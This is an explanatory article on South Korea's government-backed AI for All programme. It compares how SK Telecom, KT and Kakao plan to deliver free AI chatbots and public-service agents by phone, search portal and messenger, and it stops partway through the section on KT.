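# South Korea's free AI for All agents: tasks, delivery channels and safeguards

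## The AI for All programme and its three operators

AI for All (in Korean *Modu-ui AI*, which some English-language reports translate as "AI for Everyone") is a South Korean government programme that aims to give every citizen a free AI service built mainly on Korean models. The Ministry of Science and ICT is in charge of it, and three groups of companies are building the services. SK Telecom and KT, two of the country's three mobile carriers, each lead one group, and Kakao, which runs the KakaoTalk messenger, leads the third. Each group will run its own service, so people can use one or several.

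As of 6 December 2026, the public cannot use any of the services. They have been in closed beta, open only to invited users, since mid-October, and the ministry has confirmed a launch on 15 December, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under govt.-led project to launch Dec. 15* (2026).

### What the government is buying

The programme supports companies that turn existing AI models into services, rather than paying for new models. It provides graphics processors this year and, from 2027, a budget that Money Today's *'AI for All'* (2026) put at 250 billion won a year. In return, each group must offer the public two products, which officials described at a briefing for bidders on 21 July, as 안 (2026) reported in *전국민 제공 '모두의 AI' 9월 베타·12월 서비스⋯"10여개社 경쟁할 듯"*. One is a general-purpose chatbot like ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, for everyday questions, information search and drafting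 documents. The other is a public-service agent, an AI system that carries out steps for a user as well as answering questions. It is meant to find public services that a person needs, alert them in advance, check eligibility and file the application. Bidders also had to propose specialised agents in fields where they were already strong.

The essential functions of the chatbot and the public-service agent should, in principle, be free and have no usage limit, but companies may put advertising or fees on specialised and advanced features. Even free access to the essential functions has looked less certain since a cabinet meeting on 1 December, when President Lee Jae Myung called free provision undesirable and asked for a scheme that is not free but places no burden on people, as 최 (2026) reported in *李 “무료 반대”…15일 첫선 '모두의 AI' 구독료, 지역화폐로 환급될까*. Lee argued that people look down on what costs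 nothing, and that companies with a guaranteed subsidy have little reason to work hard. He suggested coupons that citizens could spend on the service of their choice, and extra benefits for frequent users, whose use yields training data. Edaily's *'모두의 AI' 15일 출격…바우처·데이터 배당 검토* (2026), published the same day, still described the service launching on 15 December as free, with vouchers and a "data dividend" under review. The launch terms therefore appear unchanged, but the terms may change for 2027.

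According to the July briefing, the rule on models has two parts. Korean models that meet the standard of the government's independent foundation model project must make up at least 50% of the service, and at least 30% must come from Korean models that another company developed. The project is a separate scheme for models that Korean developers build themselves, for instance by training them from scratch. News reports often shorten the rule to "at least half domestic". Operators may use foreign models only for functions that Korean ones handle poorly, such as very hard reasoning or work that mixes text with images and sound. *'모두의 AI' 국산 모델이 원칙·외산은 필요 최소로…10개 컨소 참여 전망* (박, 2026) gives the minimum in the bid guide as 80% domestic, with higher marks for bidders who exceed it, which fits the sum of 50 and 30.

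The accounts do not fully agree. An official told the July briefing that a bidder with no model of its own could meet the 50% condition with another company's model and would then meet the 30% condition as well. Taken literally, this means the bidder could meet both conditions at 50%, so either the 80% floor is a separate condition or the official was imprecise. Kim Ji-hoon, who heads SK Telecom's AI business, gave a third version, according to the transcript in *SKT, Kakao, and KTCorporation to Simultaneously Launch 'AI for Everyone' Service* (Han and Shin, 2026). He described the guideline as a 50-30-20 split in which no single model may supply more than 50%, whereas the briefing set a minimum share for a whole class of models. It is also unclear what the percentages measure, though in July the ministry was considering a count of output tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces.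 The safest summary is that at least half of the service must run on models that meet the independence standard, and that Korean models should supply about four-fifths overall.

### Why the government wants it

The ministry announced the plan on 13 July to reduce reliance on foreign AI and narrow the digital divide. *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year* (Koh, 2026), an article on the government's website, links the first aim to the complaint that foreign companies strictly limit their free versions and could raise prices or withdraw a service without Korea having any say. On the second aim, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said in a speech that everyone should learn AI as they learn the Korean alphabet and arithmetic, and that in the long run every citizen should have an agent (정, 2026, *연내 무료 국산 AI 챗봇 나온다…'모두의 AI' 사업 착수*).

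This reliance is well documented. ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, had nearly 23 million Korean users in February, in a population of 51 million, according to The Star's *South Korea promises free homegrown AI chatbot this year* (2026). The Next Web's *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access* gives 23.45 million for April, from the bidding documents, compared with 8.45 million for Gemini and 2.41 million for Anthropic's Claude. By September ChatGPT had about 24.7 million users, according to ZDNet Korea's *생성형 AI 앱 순위 공개* (2026). *한국인 1800만명 '챗GPT' 쓴다⋯사용시간은 2배↑* (최, 2026) reported a lower figure of 18.76 million for October, but this does not indicate a decline, because it comes from a different research service, Mobile Index, which counts only the phone app and excludes the web. By Mobile Index's count, the app grew by 43.8% in a year.

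Kim and Han (2026), in *AI Will Handle Public Complaints Too*, reported in July that Korea had about 23 million users of generative AI but only about 2 million paying subscribers, and that the government was aiming mainly at the other 21 million. Both numbers are probably too low by now. The ministry took its 23 million from a 2025 survey of internet use, and ChatGPT alone has since passed that number of users. Edaily's *생성형 AI 유료 구독, 월평균 3만6000원 쓴다”…40대 지출 '최대'* (2026) covered an October survey by a marketing company in the SK group, in which about one respondent in four paid for AI, at roughly 36,000 won a month on average. A quarter of 23 million would be nearly 6 million people. But more than 80% of those respondents had used AI, compared with two-thirds of citizens in the government's survey, so the marketing company may have reached people who were more interested in AI than the general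 public.

These figures support the worry about dependence more than the case for another free chatbot. Most Koreans who use AI already use it for free. Price can hardly be the main reason the remaining third of citizens don't, since ChatGPT has free versions. Difficulty with apps and websites is a likelier obstacle, and SK Telecom gives it as the reason for offering its service by telephone. Bae, the minister, seems to accept that most users already have free AI. "We need to provide services that are even better," he told reporters, according to The Standard's *South Korea promises free homegrown AI chatbot this year*, and the priority would be public-service agents with functions that foreign platforms lack. Kim Se-woong, a Kakao vice president, said more frankly at the September kickoff that Korean services would struggle for now to beat the American companies on performance alone. Much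 of the case for the programme therefore depends on the agents.

### How an agent differs from a chatbot

A chatbot answers questions. If someone asks how to get a copy of a resident registration, it can explain where to apply, but the person still has to apply.

An agent combines the same kind of language model with software that can act. The model only produces text, but developers give it a list of tools, such as a map search, a clinic's booking system or a payment service, with a description of each. When the model writes a request for a tool in an agreed format, the software sends it on, usually through an API, a defined interface that lets one company's software send requests to another's. The result goes back to the model, which uses it to choose the next step.

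Suppose a user wants a table for four near the office on Friday evening. The agent searches for restaurants nearby, queries a booking system, finds the first choice full and tries the second. It then shows the user what it has found and submits the reservation once the user agrees. The model works out these steps as results arrive instead of following a preset sequence, which makes an agent more flexible than a booking form but also harder to predict. Submitting the reservation is a delegated action, one the agent takes in the user's name, and a mistake there does more harm than a wrong answer.

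All three groups have said they want their agents to act for users. Financial News' kickoff report, *AI for All to Launch This Year* (2026), described services that would handle applications, reservations and payments. The services will probably do less than this on 15 December. At the July briefing, an official said this year's job was a chatbot linked to some public functions. Kakao said its beta would start with a basic chatbot, and SK Telecom named a chatbot and search. 안 (2026) reported in *KT컨소시엄 17개사 한자리에⋯'모두의 AI' 12월 출시 준비 속도* that KT's group had said in October that its first service would focus on answering questions about topics such as the weather, shares and well-known people. Han (2026) wrote in *SKT, Kakao, and KTCorporation Emerge as Final Winners of “AI for Everyone* that the main improvements to the agents would come in 2027.

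### The three operators

The ministry had expected about ten bids and received six. The losing bidders were a group led by the software company ESTsoft and two firms that bid alone, MKD and Xenon, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Mobile Carriers Join Forces for "AI for Everyone" Project*. Naver, which runs Korea's largest mobile platform and has its own language model, did not take part. Nam (2026) reported in *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public* that Naver thought the timetable was tight and the likely return small, given the requirement to use other companies' models.

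The table takes its partner lists from Nam, its company counts from Money Today, and its service names from *SKT는 전화, 카카오는 카톡, KT는 TV…'모두의 AI' 15일 출시* (김, 2026), which lists the names the ministry made public on 2 December.

| Operator | Service name | Main channel | Main partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom (20 companies) | A.dot All | Phone calls and text messages | Liner (AI search), Shinhan Card, Hana Card, Tmap Mobility (navigation), Goodoc (clinic bookings) |
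| KT (17 companies) | Ieum Cube | Daum search portal, partner websites and television | Daum, Upstage (AI models), Musinsa (fashion), Zigbang (property), BC Card |
| Kakao (15 companies) | TokTok Baksa ("Dr TokTok") | KakaoTalk messenger | LG Uplus (mobile carrier), LG AI Research, Seoul National University Hospital, Shinhan Bank |

All three of Korea's mobile carriers are taking part, as LG Uplus is in Kakao's group. The groups also share suppliers. SK Telecom and KT both plan to use Upstage's Solar models and Motif Technologies' Motif 3, while SK Telecom and Kakao both plan to use LG AI Research's K-EXAONE 2.0. The 30% rule makes some sharing hard to avoid because Korea has few developers of large models. As a result, the three services may differ more in how people reach them and which companies they connect to than in their models.

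### From bidding to launch

Bidding opened on 13 July and closed on 11 August. The ministry chose the winners on 28 August, after a written round and a presentation that included a video of a working prototype, and held the kickoff meeting on 4 September. It has not published the scores but said the three winners finished almost level and well ahead of the rest. Selection left the companies less than sixteen weeks before the launch on 15 December. An official conceded in July that the schedule was tight but argued that it was feasible because the companies would start from existing models.

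The beta was planned for September, as many reports from the summer said, but it slipped to October. The kickoff transcript contains several reasons. SK Telecom wanted to wait until after Chuseok, the autumn harvest holiday, and Kakao was aiming for mid-October. KT thought its basic features could be ready in late September or early October, but it wanted to tie the service closely to search first and warned that a closed test might push the date back. The ministry wanted a closed test. Kim Kyung-man, its head of AI policy, said that a new service called for caution, especially with personal information, and that a limited group should try it first.

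The closed beta began on 16 October. 유 (2026) reported in *SKT·KT·카카오 '모두의 AI' 베타 돌입···전화·검색·카톡으로 승부수* that the first testers came from the participating companies and public bodies. The operators meant to check how well the services carried out tasks and how stable they were. These testers are an odd sample for a programme meant to reach people who have never used AI, so the launch may be the first real test with that audience.

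### Separate sign-up, one brand

Kim Kyung-man said at the kickoff that people will probably have to register with each service separately because the three groups run on different platforms. Separate registration would also fit the bidding terms, which required each operator to launch a distinct AI for All service. Operators could link this service to their existing products, but could not merely add a few functions to an existing app.

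The ministry still wanted the public to see one programme. In September it was discussing a joint logo and brand with the operators, and perhaps a common marketplace or entry point, and was considering a public contest to choose the name, according to *'모두의 AI' 하나로 묶일까…정부 "공동 브랜드·접점 검토"* (안, 2026). On 2 December the ministry confirmed "AI for All" as the common brand, which all three operators had preferred among the candidates. Each service will show the brand on screen beside its own name. 김 reported no decision on a shared entry point or a single log-in.

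The three operators may not work together closely behind that brand. Bae promised in September that the programme would "never encourage competition among the consortia". But at the same event, Kim Kyung-man said that next year's support for computing would probably depend on actual use, with the first comparison possible around March. Lee's coupons would also make the operators compete directly for each user.

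## Kakao's agent in the KakaoTalk messenger

Kakao's group is building its AI for All service, TokTok Baksa, to open from inside KakaoTalk, an app that almost everyone in the country already has. KakaoTalk has about 50 million users, as 박 (2026) reported in *유료 AI 성능의 90%”…‘모두의 AI’ 살펴보니*. In *[모두의 AI③] 카카오 "톡하면 AI가 임무 완수하는 완결형 추구⋯10월 시범 서비스* (정, 2026), an interview from September, Kakao vice president Kim Se-woong said people will reach the service through KakaoTalk or by telephone, and stressed that neither requires a new app.

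Installation is one obstacle. Yoo Yong-ha, who leads the product, described another at Kakao's developer conference, "if kakao", on 14 October: people new to AI may not know what to ask. The service will therefore offer sample questions on subjects such as welfare benefits and festivals. Yoo said users will not have to know which tool they need or word a request perfectly, according to *카카오, '모두의 AI' 연내 출시…MAU 500만명 목표* (변, 2026).

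Kakao also relies on the messenger for fast growth. Its chief executive, Chung Shin-a, set targets of 5 million monthly users in December 2026, 10 million at the end of 2027 and 30 million by 2030, as 김 (2026) reported in *[현장] '모두의 AI' 연내 출시 속도…3개 컨소시엄 핵심 전략은*. A launch on 15 December leaves 17 days to reach 5 million, about a tenth of KakaoTalk's users. For comparison, Pickle, an agent app from a Korean start-up based in the United States, took just over 40 days to pass 400,000 monthly users, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea to debut gov't-backed AI agents, heating up competition with Pickle*. Kim based Kakao's target partly on how quickly the payment service KakaoPay grew when it started inside KakaoTalk, and said the target also expressed what the group felt it had to achieve.

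The target is plausible if Kakao follows its plan to give the service a place on KakaoTalk's main screens at full launch. But monthly active users include everyone who uses a service at least once in a month, even those who try it out of curiosity and never return. Kakao intends to check whether people come back and whether the service keeps track of the conversation and completes tasks. Those results would be better evidence that people find the agent useful.

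### From opening the service to a finished task

Users will find the service in KakaoTalk's friends tab or chat list, according to 김 (2026) in *'모두의 AI' 16일 정부 첫 점검…SKT·KT·카카오가 꺼낸 승부수는*. Tapping it opens a web-based screen where the user types a question or request. A separate agent platform then carries out the request and returns the result to the screen. 박 describes this as happening in the KakaoTalk chat window, and it may well look that way to users, although the screen runs as a web service.

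At the conference, Yoo gave the example of a parent planning to take a child to an exhibition at the weekend. The agent would check the venue and opening times, compare nearby restaurants and their menus, and book a table. Software that Kakao calls the agent runtime would keep track of the job. According to ZDNet Korea's *"전 국민에 AI 에이전트 하나씩"…카카오, '모두의 AI' 청사진 공개* (2026), it would record what the user currently wants, which task it has given to each agent and what the outside services have finished. The last record matters for bookings because a system that tracked only its own steps could tell the parent that the table was booked before the restaurant had accepted the request.

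Kakao also wants the conversation to keep a record of what information the user saw and which institution supplied it, so the user could return later and ask how a rule or benefit applies to their case.

For tasks that take longer than one conversation, Kim said the service would follow up with a KakaoTalk notification or a text message. For instance, if an older person qualified for a public benefit, the agent would explain it, file the application and keep helping until the person received it.

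Yoo said that the closed beta would offer only some functions, and that Kakao mainly wanted to learn whether this way of asking questions helped people find information that suited them. Good results from the beta would therefore be weak evidence of how reliably the agent makes bookings.

### Why Kakao separated the screen from the platform

The bidding terms already ruled out merely adding a few functions to KakaoTalk, but Kim explained the split by saying it made the service easy to attach to the messenger. Developers can have a messenger open a web page without rebuilding the app around it, and they can usually change the page without asking everyone to install an update.

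The split also means that KakaoTalk is only one possible front end. People can open the same screen in a browser on a PC, and other companies can place it in their own services or use the agent platform behind it. Kim said that Government24, the government's main website for certificates, applications and benefits, could also serve as a front end, letting citizens use Kakao's agent without going through KakaoTalk. He was describing a direction for the platform, though, and Kakao has not described Government24 as an access point for launch.

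### What LG contributes

Four LG companies belong to Kakao's group. The most important is LG Uplus, the mobile carrier. Its executive Ko Jin-tae said in the September interview that Kakao was strong in apps, while LG Uplus would run the AI models and the graphics processors together. The group planned to use two models from Kakao's Kanana family and two from LG AI Research's EXAONE family. This combination should help Kakao meet the 30% rule on models from other developers. LG CNS, LG's IT services company, contributes systems integration, and LG Electronics is the fourth LG member.

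Kakao leads the consortium and LG Uplus is the core participant, according to mt.co.kr's *Anyone uses AI via KakaoTalk"... Kakao-LG Mega Consortium* (2026). Financial News' *Kakao to Launch 'AI for All' on KakaoTalk* (2026) refers to "a consortium led by LG Uplus", but this appears to be a mistake.

LG Uplus also provides the second channel, a telephone service for people who prefer speaking to typing. Kakao announced it when the ministry selected the group in August, and 박 listed it on 2 December among the features prepared for launch. It is still unclear whether SK Telecom and KT customers will be able to call it, or whether callers will be able to do everything KakaoTalk users can.

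### The marketplace for outside agents

Kakao is also developing a marketplace, similar to an app store, where outside developers register agents and users choose the ones they need. Kakao and LG do not intend to build every agent themselves.

In August, Kakao and its subsidiary Kakao Enterprise won a separate science ministry project to build the marketplace, worth about 11 billion won in public and private money and running until December 2027. ZDNet Korea reported that the marketplace would handle every stage from registering and checking an agent to running it and paying its developer. It would also let users combine agents, and would not tie developers to one cloud provider or AI model. Kakao aimed to open a first version by the end of 2026 and a second in 2027, with a studio for building agents. The marketplace may therefore not open when TokTok Baksa launches on 15 December.

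Developers can already test their work on PlayMCP, a Kakao platform named after the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. For example, a developer who wants agents to search a library catalogue writes an MCP server, a program that describes the search tool in the standard format and carries out requests for it. An AI system that supports the standard can then use the catalogue without a custom connection. On PlayMCP, the developer can see whether a model picks the tool at the right moment and uses the result properly. Kakao plans to link PlayMCP to the marketplace, with vetting of outside agents, and to connect PlayMCP's tools to its AI for All service.

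변 (2026) reported in *카카오 '플레이MCP' 서버 1년 새 31배 늘었다…에이전트 생태계 확장* that PlayMCP had 468 public servers on 16 September, about 31 times as many as when it opened a little over a year earlier. The growth looks less dramatic because it started from about 15 servers. The total shows that developers are interested, but a server supplies tools and is not a finished agent, and the count does not measure how many people use each server.

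To attract more developers, Yoo promised that those who connect their agents would get data on usage, success rates, delays and errors, and in the long run a way to earn money from use. He said he hoped small teams and individual developers would follow the large companies.

Kim said that the bidding conditions made it hard for companies with impaired capital, including some start-ups, to join the formal consortium. A company's capital is impaired when losses have reduced its net assets below the capital that shareholders paid in. This can easily happen to young companies that spend heavily before they earn much, even if their technology is good. Kakao therefore set up a separate "ecosystem alliance" through which these start-ups, and companies that arrived after the bid, can help develop the service. By October the alliance had 19 members and the consortium 15, according to 정 (2026), in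 *카톡서 "나한테 맞는 복지 혜택 알려줘"⋯카카오 '모두의 AI'로 생활 속 질문 '척척'*, which is why some articles describe a consortium of 34.

### What Kakao showed in October and what is due in December

At the October conference, Yoo showed screens from the closed beta and described tasks that the agent should eventually perform. The ministry's announcement of 2 December was more modest. According to 김, the ministry said that users would talk to a character named Boksimi, ask questions, keep track of things they need to do and submit applications. On the same day, 박 gave a longer list that included bookings and payments.

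| Function | Status on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Answering questions, with suggested topics | Kakao presented it in October; due at launch |
| Finding welfare benefits that suit the user's region and situation | Kakao described it as an example in October |
| Keeping track of tasks and submitting applications | The ministry announced it for launch |
| Finding and booking a restaurant | Kakao described it as an example in October; 박 lists bookings for launch |
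| Paying within the conversation | Kakao announced it in September; 박 lists it for launch |
| Using the agent by telephone | Kakao announced it in August; 박 lists it for launch |
| Personal agents that users design by conversation | Kakao plans to introduce them in stages from 2027 |

Payment is the least certain of the functions listed for December. The ministry's description does not mention it, and in September Kim promised only a basic chatbot at first, with as much agent capability as the group could manage. On 15 December, the service is therefore more likely to offer answers and some applications than to take a purchase from search to payment.

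Users would be able to decide how the personal agents planned for 2027 work. Yoo gave the example of someone asking for an agent to help book health check-ups around their schedule and preferences. Through conversation, the user would set the agent's role, the order of its steps and when it must ask for confirmation.

Two other new Kakao products are easy to confuse with TokTok Baksa. Kanana Space is a voice assistant within KakaoTalk. In an October demonstration, it picked out work-related messages from a user's chats and read out a deadline, as 정 (2026) reported in *카카오 "AI로 다음 10년도 연결"⋯'말하면 척척' 카톡 AI 비서 12월 시범 운영*. Its closed beta is also due in December, for applicants whom Kakao selects. Kanvas runs on a PC and assembles an agent from a user's description, much like the personal agents Kakao plans for AI for All.

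This overlap could become a problem for the public service. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon warned the operators in September that people would be very disappointed if AI for All differed little from what carriers and platforms already offered. KakaoTalk users may soon be able to compare TokTok Baksa with Kakao's own assistant in the same app.

### The "Dr. TalkTalk" filing

Kakao applied on 19 November to register two trademarks, the Korean name *Toktok Baksa* (톡톡박사) and the English "Dr.TalkTalk". *Baksa* means someone with a doctorate, and *tok* is the Korean spelling of the "Talk" in KakaoTalk. When ZDNet Korea reported the filing four days later, the applications were awaiting examination, and Kakao said it had not yet chosen a name for its AI for All service. The ministry announced on 2 December that the service will launch as TokTok Baksa. English-language reports often use the English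 name, Dr. TalkTalk.

The applications cover eight classes of goods and services. The services listed include searching the internet, ordering products for a user, managing appointments and answering telephone calls. They also include advice on financial assets, tax consultations, bill payment and acting as an intermediary for mobile payments. The list fits an agent that acts for its user, and the financial services suggest that Kakao wants room to expand into finance.

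It does not show which functions Kakao has built. Companies often claim many uses to protect a name. SK Telecom's application for A.dot All, for example, covers humanoid robots. Kim said in September that public services would be the main focus this year, so the claim in the summary above Nam's article that Kakao's agent "will focus on financial services" goes too far.

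## SK Telecom's agent by phone call and text message

SK Telecom's group plans to let citizens phone or text its agent with requests, and to have the agent phone restaurants, public offices or relatives on their behalf. The ministry has said that people will be able to use A.dot All, SK Telecom's service, by call and text when it launches on 15 December. It has not confirmed that the agent will be able to place calls at launch.

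### Who the phone line is for

At the September kickoff, Kim Ji-hoon of SK Telecom said that one phone call or one line of text would be enough for people who find apps and websites hard to use, according to 안's transcript. Users contact a designated number and the AI answers, with no app to install. The service is aimed particularly at older people, as 최 and 윤 (2026) reported in *전화·포털·카톡 ‘AI비서’ 3사 승부… 개인정보·안전성 관건*. SK Telecom will also offer an app and a website. Kim said in an interview with 서 (2026), *SKT "AI가 대신 전화해 병원·택시 예약⋯실행형 에이전트로 승부"*, that users could either ask the agent in the app to make a call or phone the agent themselves.

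The telephone suits this audience because they already know how to use it. It is less helpful to people who don't know what to ask. Kakao hopes to solve that problem with sample questions on the screen, but SK Telecom's agent would have to suggest topics aloud to callers. If SK Telecom requires people to register first, it is unclear how they would do so by phone. It is also unclear whether customers of other carriers will get the same service. SK Telecom had about 22.5 million mobile lines in June, as 서 (2026) reported in *SKT, 정부 '모두의AI' 사업 참여…2250만 통신 회선 기반 확산*. A large part of the population therefore uses KT, LG Uplus or a smaller company.

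### What a call or a text can carry

SK Telecom has said little about how its voice system works, but phone agents often use speech recognition software to turn the caller's words into text for a language model, and other software to read the model's reply aloud. If a caller asks when the swimming pool closes, the agent may have to ask which pool and then look up the opening hours. The caller can't see that a search is running, as a user could on a screen, so a pause of several seconds sounds like a lost connection. Names, addresses and numbers are also easy to mishear, so a careful agent would read them back before acting on them.

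Text messages avoid the speech steps and leave a written record, which helps when the answer is an address or an appointment time. But a plain text message cannot show a form to fill in or a table of ten options to compare. The agent could send a link instead, though many people will have texted to avoid using a website.

Proving identity is harder. A phone number identifies a line, but the person holding the phone may be someone else, or may use a line that a relative registered. This matters far more for issuing an official certificate than for answering a question about opening hours. SK Telecom is developing a function to issue 83 kinds of certificate through Government24 and PASS, the mobile carriers' identity-checking service, according to 최 and 윤. People normally use PASS through a smartphone app, so callers who want to avoid apps might still need one for some of the most useful tasks.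 SK Telecom's group promised in September that its AI would handle authentication, applications and payments for users, as Nam (2026) reported in *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts*. It is still unclear how much of this will work for someone with only a basic phone.

### How the agent would book a restaurant

Yoon Hyun-sang, who heads planning for SK Telecom's A. services, explained on 14 October how the agent would book a table by phone. According to 김, the user asks for a restaurant and the agent looks for suitable ones. Once the user picks one, the agent phones it from the user's number. It tells whoever answers that it is an AI agent acting for the user, then checks the time and number of people. It can also ask whether the restaurant has parking or a private room, and whether the user can bring a dog.

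Staff may be more willing to answer when the agent calls from the customer's own mobile number rather than a call-centre line, and they can ring the customer back if something changes. The customer will not have heard the original conversation, so the agent needs to tell them exactly what it agreed. SK Telecom is well placed to put such calls through for its own subscribers, but it is less clear how it would do so for someone with a KT number.

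The user chooses the restaurant before the call, but new choices may come up during it. If the restaurant is full at seven and offers eight, the agent could accept if that falls within limits the user set beforehand, or it could hang up, ask the user and ring again. Accepting is faster but may produce a booking the user does not want, while asking the user takes longer and someone else may take the table.

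### Why call instead of using a booking system

Yoon acknowledged that SK Telecom could connect the agent to booking companies through their APIs, but argued that the agent could then do only what the booking company supports. An API might accept a date, a time and a number of people but have no way to ask about a dog. On the phone, the agent can ask about whatever matters to the user. SK Telecom also wants the agent to be able to try booking by phone at restaurants that are not on any booking platform.

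The second reason seems stronger. A booking company can add a field for pets or parking, but it cannot take bookings for a restaurant that has never joined. SK Telecom's plans appear to fit this view, since 서 (2026), in *SKT 전화 vs KT 생활서비스 vs 카카오 카톡·…'모두의 AI' 3사3색*, wrote that the agent would, when necessary, call restaurants and institutions that have no official API. If a restaurant does have one, the API is usually better because it returns a confirmation that the agent's software can check. After a phone call, the restaurant and the agent may have recorded different days without either noticing until the guests arrive.

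Yoo Kyung-sang, who runs SK Telecom's AI division, argued in an August column that small mistakes can build up when an agent plans, searches, uses tools and acts in sequence (reported in 안, 2026, *SKT AI CIC장 "모두의 AI, 대화 아닌 '완료된 일'로 평가돼야"*). Suppose, for example, that a booking has five steps: understanding the request, finding the restaurant, getting through, understanding the reply and reporting it correctly. If each step goes right 95% of the time, the failures are unrelated and nobody catches them, the booking succeeds only about 77% of the time. Yoo therefore wants to judge the service by how often the user's intention leads to the right result, which he said depends partly on how well an agent recovers from failure. Kim Ji-hoon also called the task success rate a more important measure than monthly users. Press coverage has not yet included a success rate for the phone calls.

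Some calls will fail because people don't want to talk to a machine. Telling staff that the caller is an AI is fair to them, but they may then hang up. A restaurant that has had trouble with automated calls or no-shows might refuse all bookings made by an AI. The agent would then have to tell the user that the restaurant declined, so that the user could call the restaurant themselves.

The agent's calls also shift work from the user to whoever answers. A person looking for a table may give up after three calls, but an agent could try a dozen restaurants with no effort from its user. If one in a hundred of the 5 million monthly users that SK Telecom hopes for asked for one call a month, the agent would place 50,000 calls a month. That is not many for a whole country, but they would probably cluster around popular restaurants and busy hours. Calls could also be a nuisance where many people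 want the same quickly changing information, such as how many patients are waiting at an evening clinic. A prototype from SK Telecom and Goodoc phones clinics to find this out.

Kim said SK Telecom was considering having AI handle bookings or tax work for small businesses and sharing the value of any extra sales with developers and platforms. If a restaurant used AI to answer the agent's call, two AI systems would be talking over a voice line, although exchanging the details through an API would work better.

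### Calls to family and suggestions before the user asks

Yoon also described personal calls. Someone who cannot talk could ask the agent to phone home, say they will be late and ask whether the family needs anything from the shops.

A text message could deliver the news about being late just as well as a call, with less risk of confusion. A call is more useful for the question about shopping, because the answer may lead to another question. But a mistake on a family call has different social consequences from a mistake in a restaurant booking. A relative who sees a familiar number and hears an unfamiliar voice may suspect a scam, particularly if the voice asks for something. In Yoon's restaurant example, the agent introduces itself as an AI at the start, and it would make sense to do the same on family calls.

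SK Telecom also wants the agent to make suggestions without being asked. In Yoon's example, a jobseeker gives the agent a CV and some job advertisements that look interesting, and the agent recommends new openings as they appear. SK Telecom is also working on having the agent analyse the CV and suggest other kinds of job the person could apply for. Job preparation was among the tasks SK Telecom announced when the ministry selected it in August, as 박 (2026) reported in *"증명서 떼고 병원 예약"...SKT, 국민 AI 서비스 10월 공개*.

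These suggestions demand less of the agent than a phone call does, because a poor one takes only a moment of the user's attention. But the service must keep the CV and continue checking for openings after the conversation ends. People would also learn to ignore the suggestions if too many were weak. Kim hopes the AI will similarly tell people about public services they need. He said this depends more on good connections to the government's APIs than on how much information SK Telecom holds.

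### What to expect on 15 December

In October, Yoon explained the restaurant call, but 김 reported that calling and the other functions that carry out tasks were still in development. SK Telecom was also reviewing possible problems with identity checks, security and payment. Six weeks later, 최 and 윤 still described calls to shops and public offices as a plan. 김 reported that in its launch announcement on 2 December, the ministry mentioned only that people could use the AI by phone and text.

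| Function | Status in October | Status for 15 December |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the AI by phone or text | In preparation | The ministry announced it for launch |
| Chatbot with search | SK Telecom planned it for the closed beta | Due at launch |
| Agent phones restaurants, shops or public offices | In development | Unconfirmed |
| Agent phones family members | In development | Unconfirmed |
| Agent suggests job openings | In development | Unconfirmed |

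In September, Kim said that SK Telecom had to prepare a chatbot, a public-service assistant and several agent functions by the end of the year, but he did not commit to including calling. Yoon said in October that SK Telecom was following the global technology companies and preferred to release quickly and improve the service as customers responded. An early, limited version of calling is therefore possible, but the main improvements to the agents are due in 2027, so at launch A.dot All is more likely to answer calls than to make them. The closed beta also gives little evidence about calling, because Kim planned to use it mainly to test whether important answers were good enough.

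### From A. to A.dot All

SK Telecom already has an AI app called A. (pronounced "A dot"). Kim wrote in a company column, *Chosen by 10 Million Users, “A.” to Lead “AI for All”*, that the app began as a beta in May 2022 and had reached 10 million monthly users. SK Telecom also renamed its calling app from T Phone to A. Phone and added call summaries and live translation, according to *Operators continue to progress with AI transformation*, an article from the mobile industry body GSMA. A. Note, which writes up meetings, left beta in June and stayed free with the same functions and usage limits, as 서 (2026) reported in *SKT '에이닷 노트' 베타 1년 만에 정식 출시*.

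SK Telecom had chosen the name A.dot All, also written A.ll, by 26 November. The service appears to be an addition to the A. app rather than a replacement. The bidding terms called for a distinct service, and SK Telecom has not announced that it will close A. or remove any of its functions. People may therefore find several products with nearly the same name, only one of which belongs to the government programme.

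A.dot All will probably not offer a choice of foreign models. Verdict reported that an earlier update gave users of A. free access to seven models: SK Telecom's own A.X, the American search service Perplexity, and versions of ChatGPT and Claude. For AI for All, Kim first wants to test whether Korean models can do everything.

A. once had a booking agent that let users choose a film and a cinema in conversation and buy tickets, but SK Telecom withdrew it because too few people used it, according to Asia Business Daily's *A.Dot Adds OpenAI Models Except for Movie Reservations*. Buying a cinema ticket in an app is already easy, so the agent saved people little effort. Phoning a restaurant that takes no online bookings takes more effort, so the new agent may have a better chance. Kim seems aware of the problem. He said in September that getting people to come back within a week was much harder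 than getting them to try a service once.

SK Telecom is aiming for 5 million monthly users of its AI for All service, A.dot All, by the end of 2026 and about 10 million in 2027. Its existing assistant, A., already has about 10 million users. If half of them tried A.dot All in December, SK Telecom would meet its first target without reaching anyone who finds apps difficult. The number of people who regularly phone or text the agent would be a better measure of whether it has reached those people.

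## KT's agent in search, partner websites and television

KT's group wants people to reach its agent through websites and screens they already use, such as a search portal, an online shop or a television. The group calls this approach "Ieum Inside", from the Korean word for a join or connection. Its AI for All service, Ieum Cube, will also have its own app and website. ZDNet Korea indicated that the likely name had surfaced by 23 November, apparently through a trademark filing that spelled it EeumCube. The ministry confirmed the name on 2 December.

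### How Ieum Inside works

KT doubts that search and conversation alone will attract people who are used to ChatGPT, as 이 (2026) reported in *앱 설치 없이 포털·쇼핑서 바로 쓴다"…KT, 대국민 AI '이음' 승부수*. It therefore offers its partners a software development kit, ready-made code that adds a "bubble" button to a company's own website or app. Someone browsing the fashion shop Musinsa could press the button and ask for a recommendation or a comparison without leaving the shop. Companies outside KT's group can also apply for the kit.

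The connection also works in the other direction, so the agent in KT's own app can fetch information from partners, such as property listings from Zigbang. Lee Jin-hyung, who heads the KT division developing the service, contrasted this two-way link with AI services that only pull outside services into their own platform, according to 서 (2026), in *KT "'모두의 AI'로 검색·쇼핑·공공 연결…국산 AI 5종 최적 활용*.

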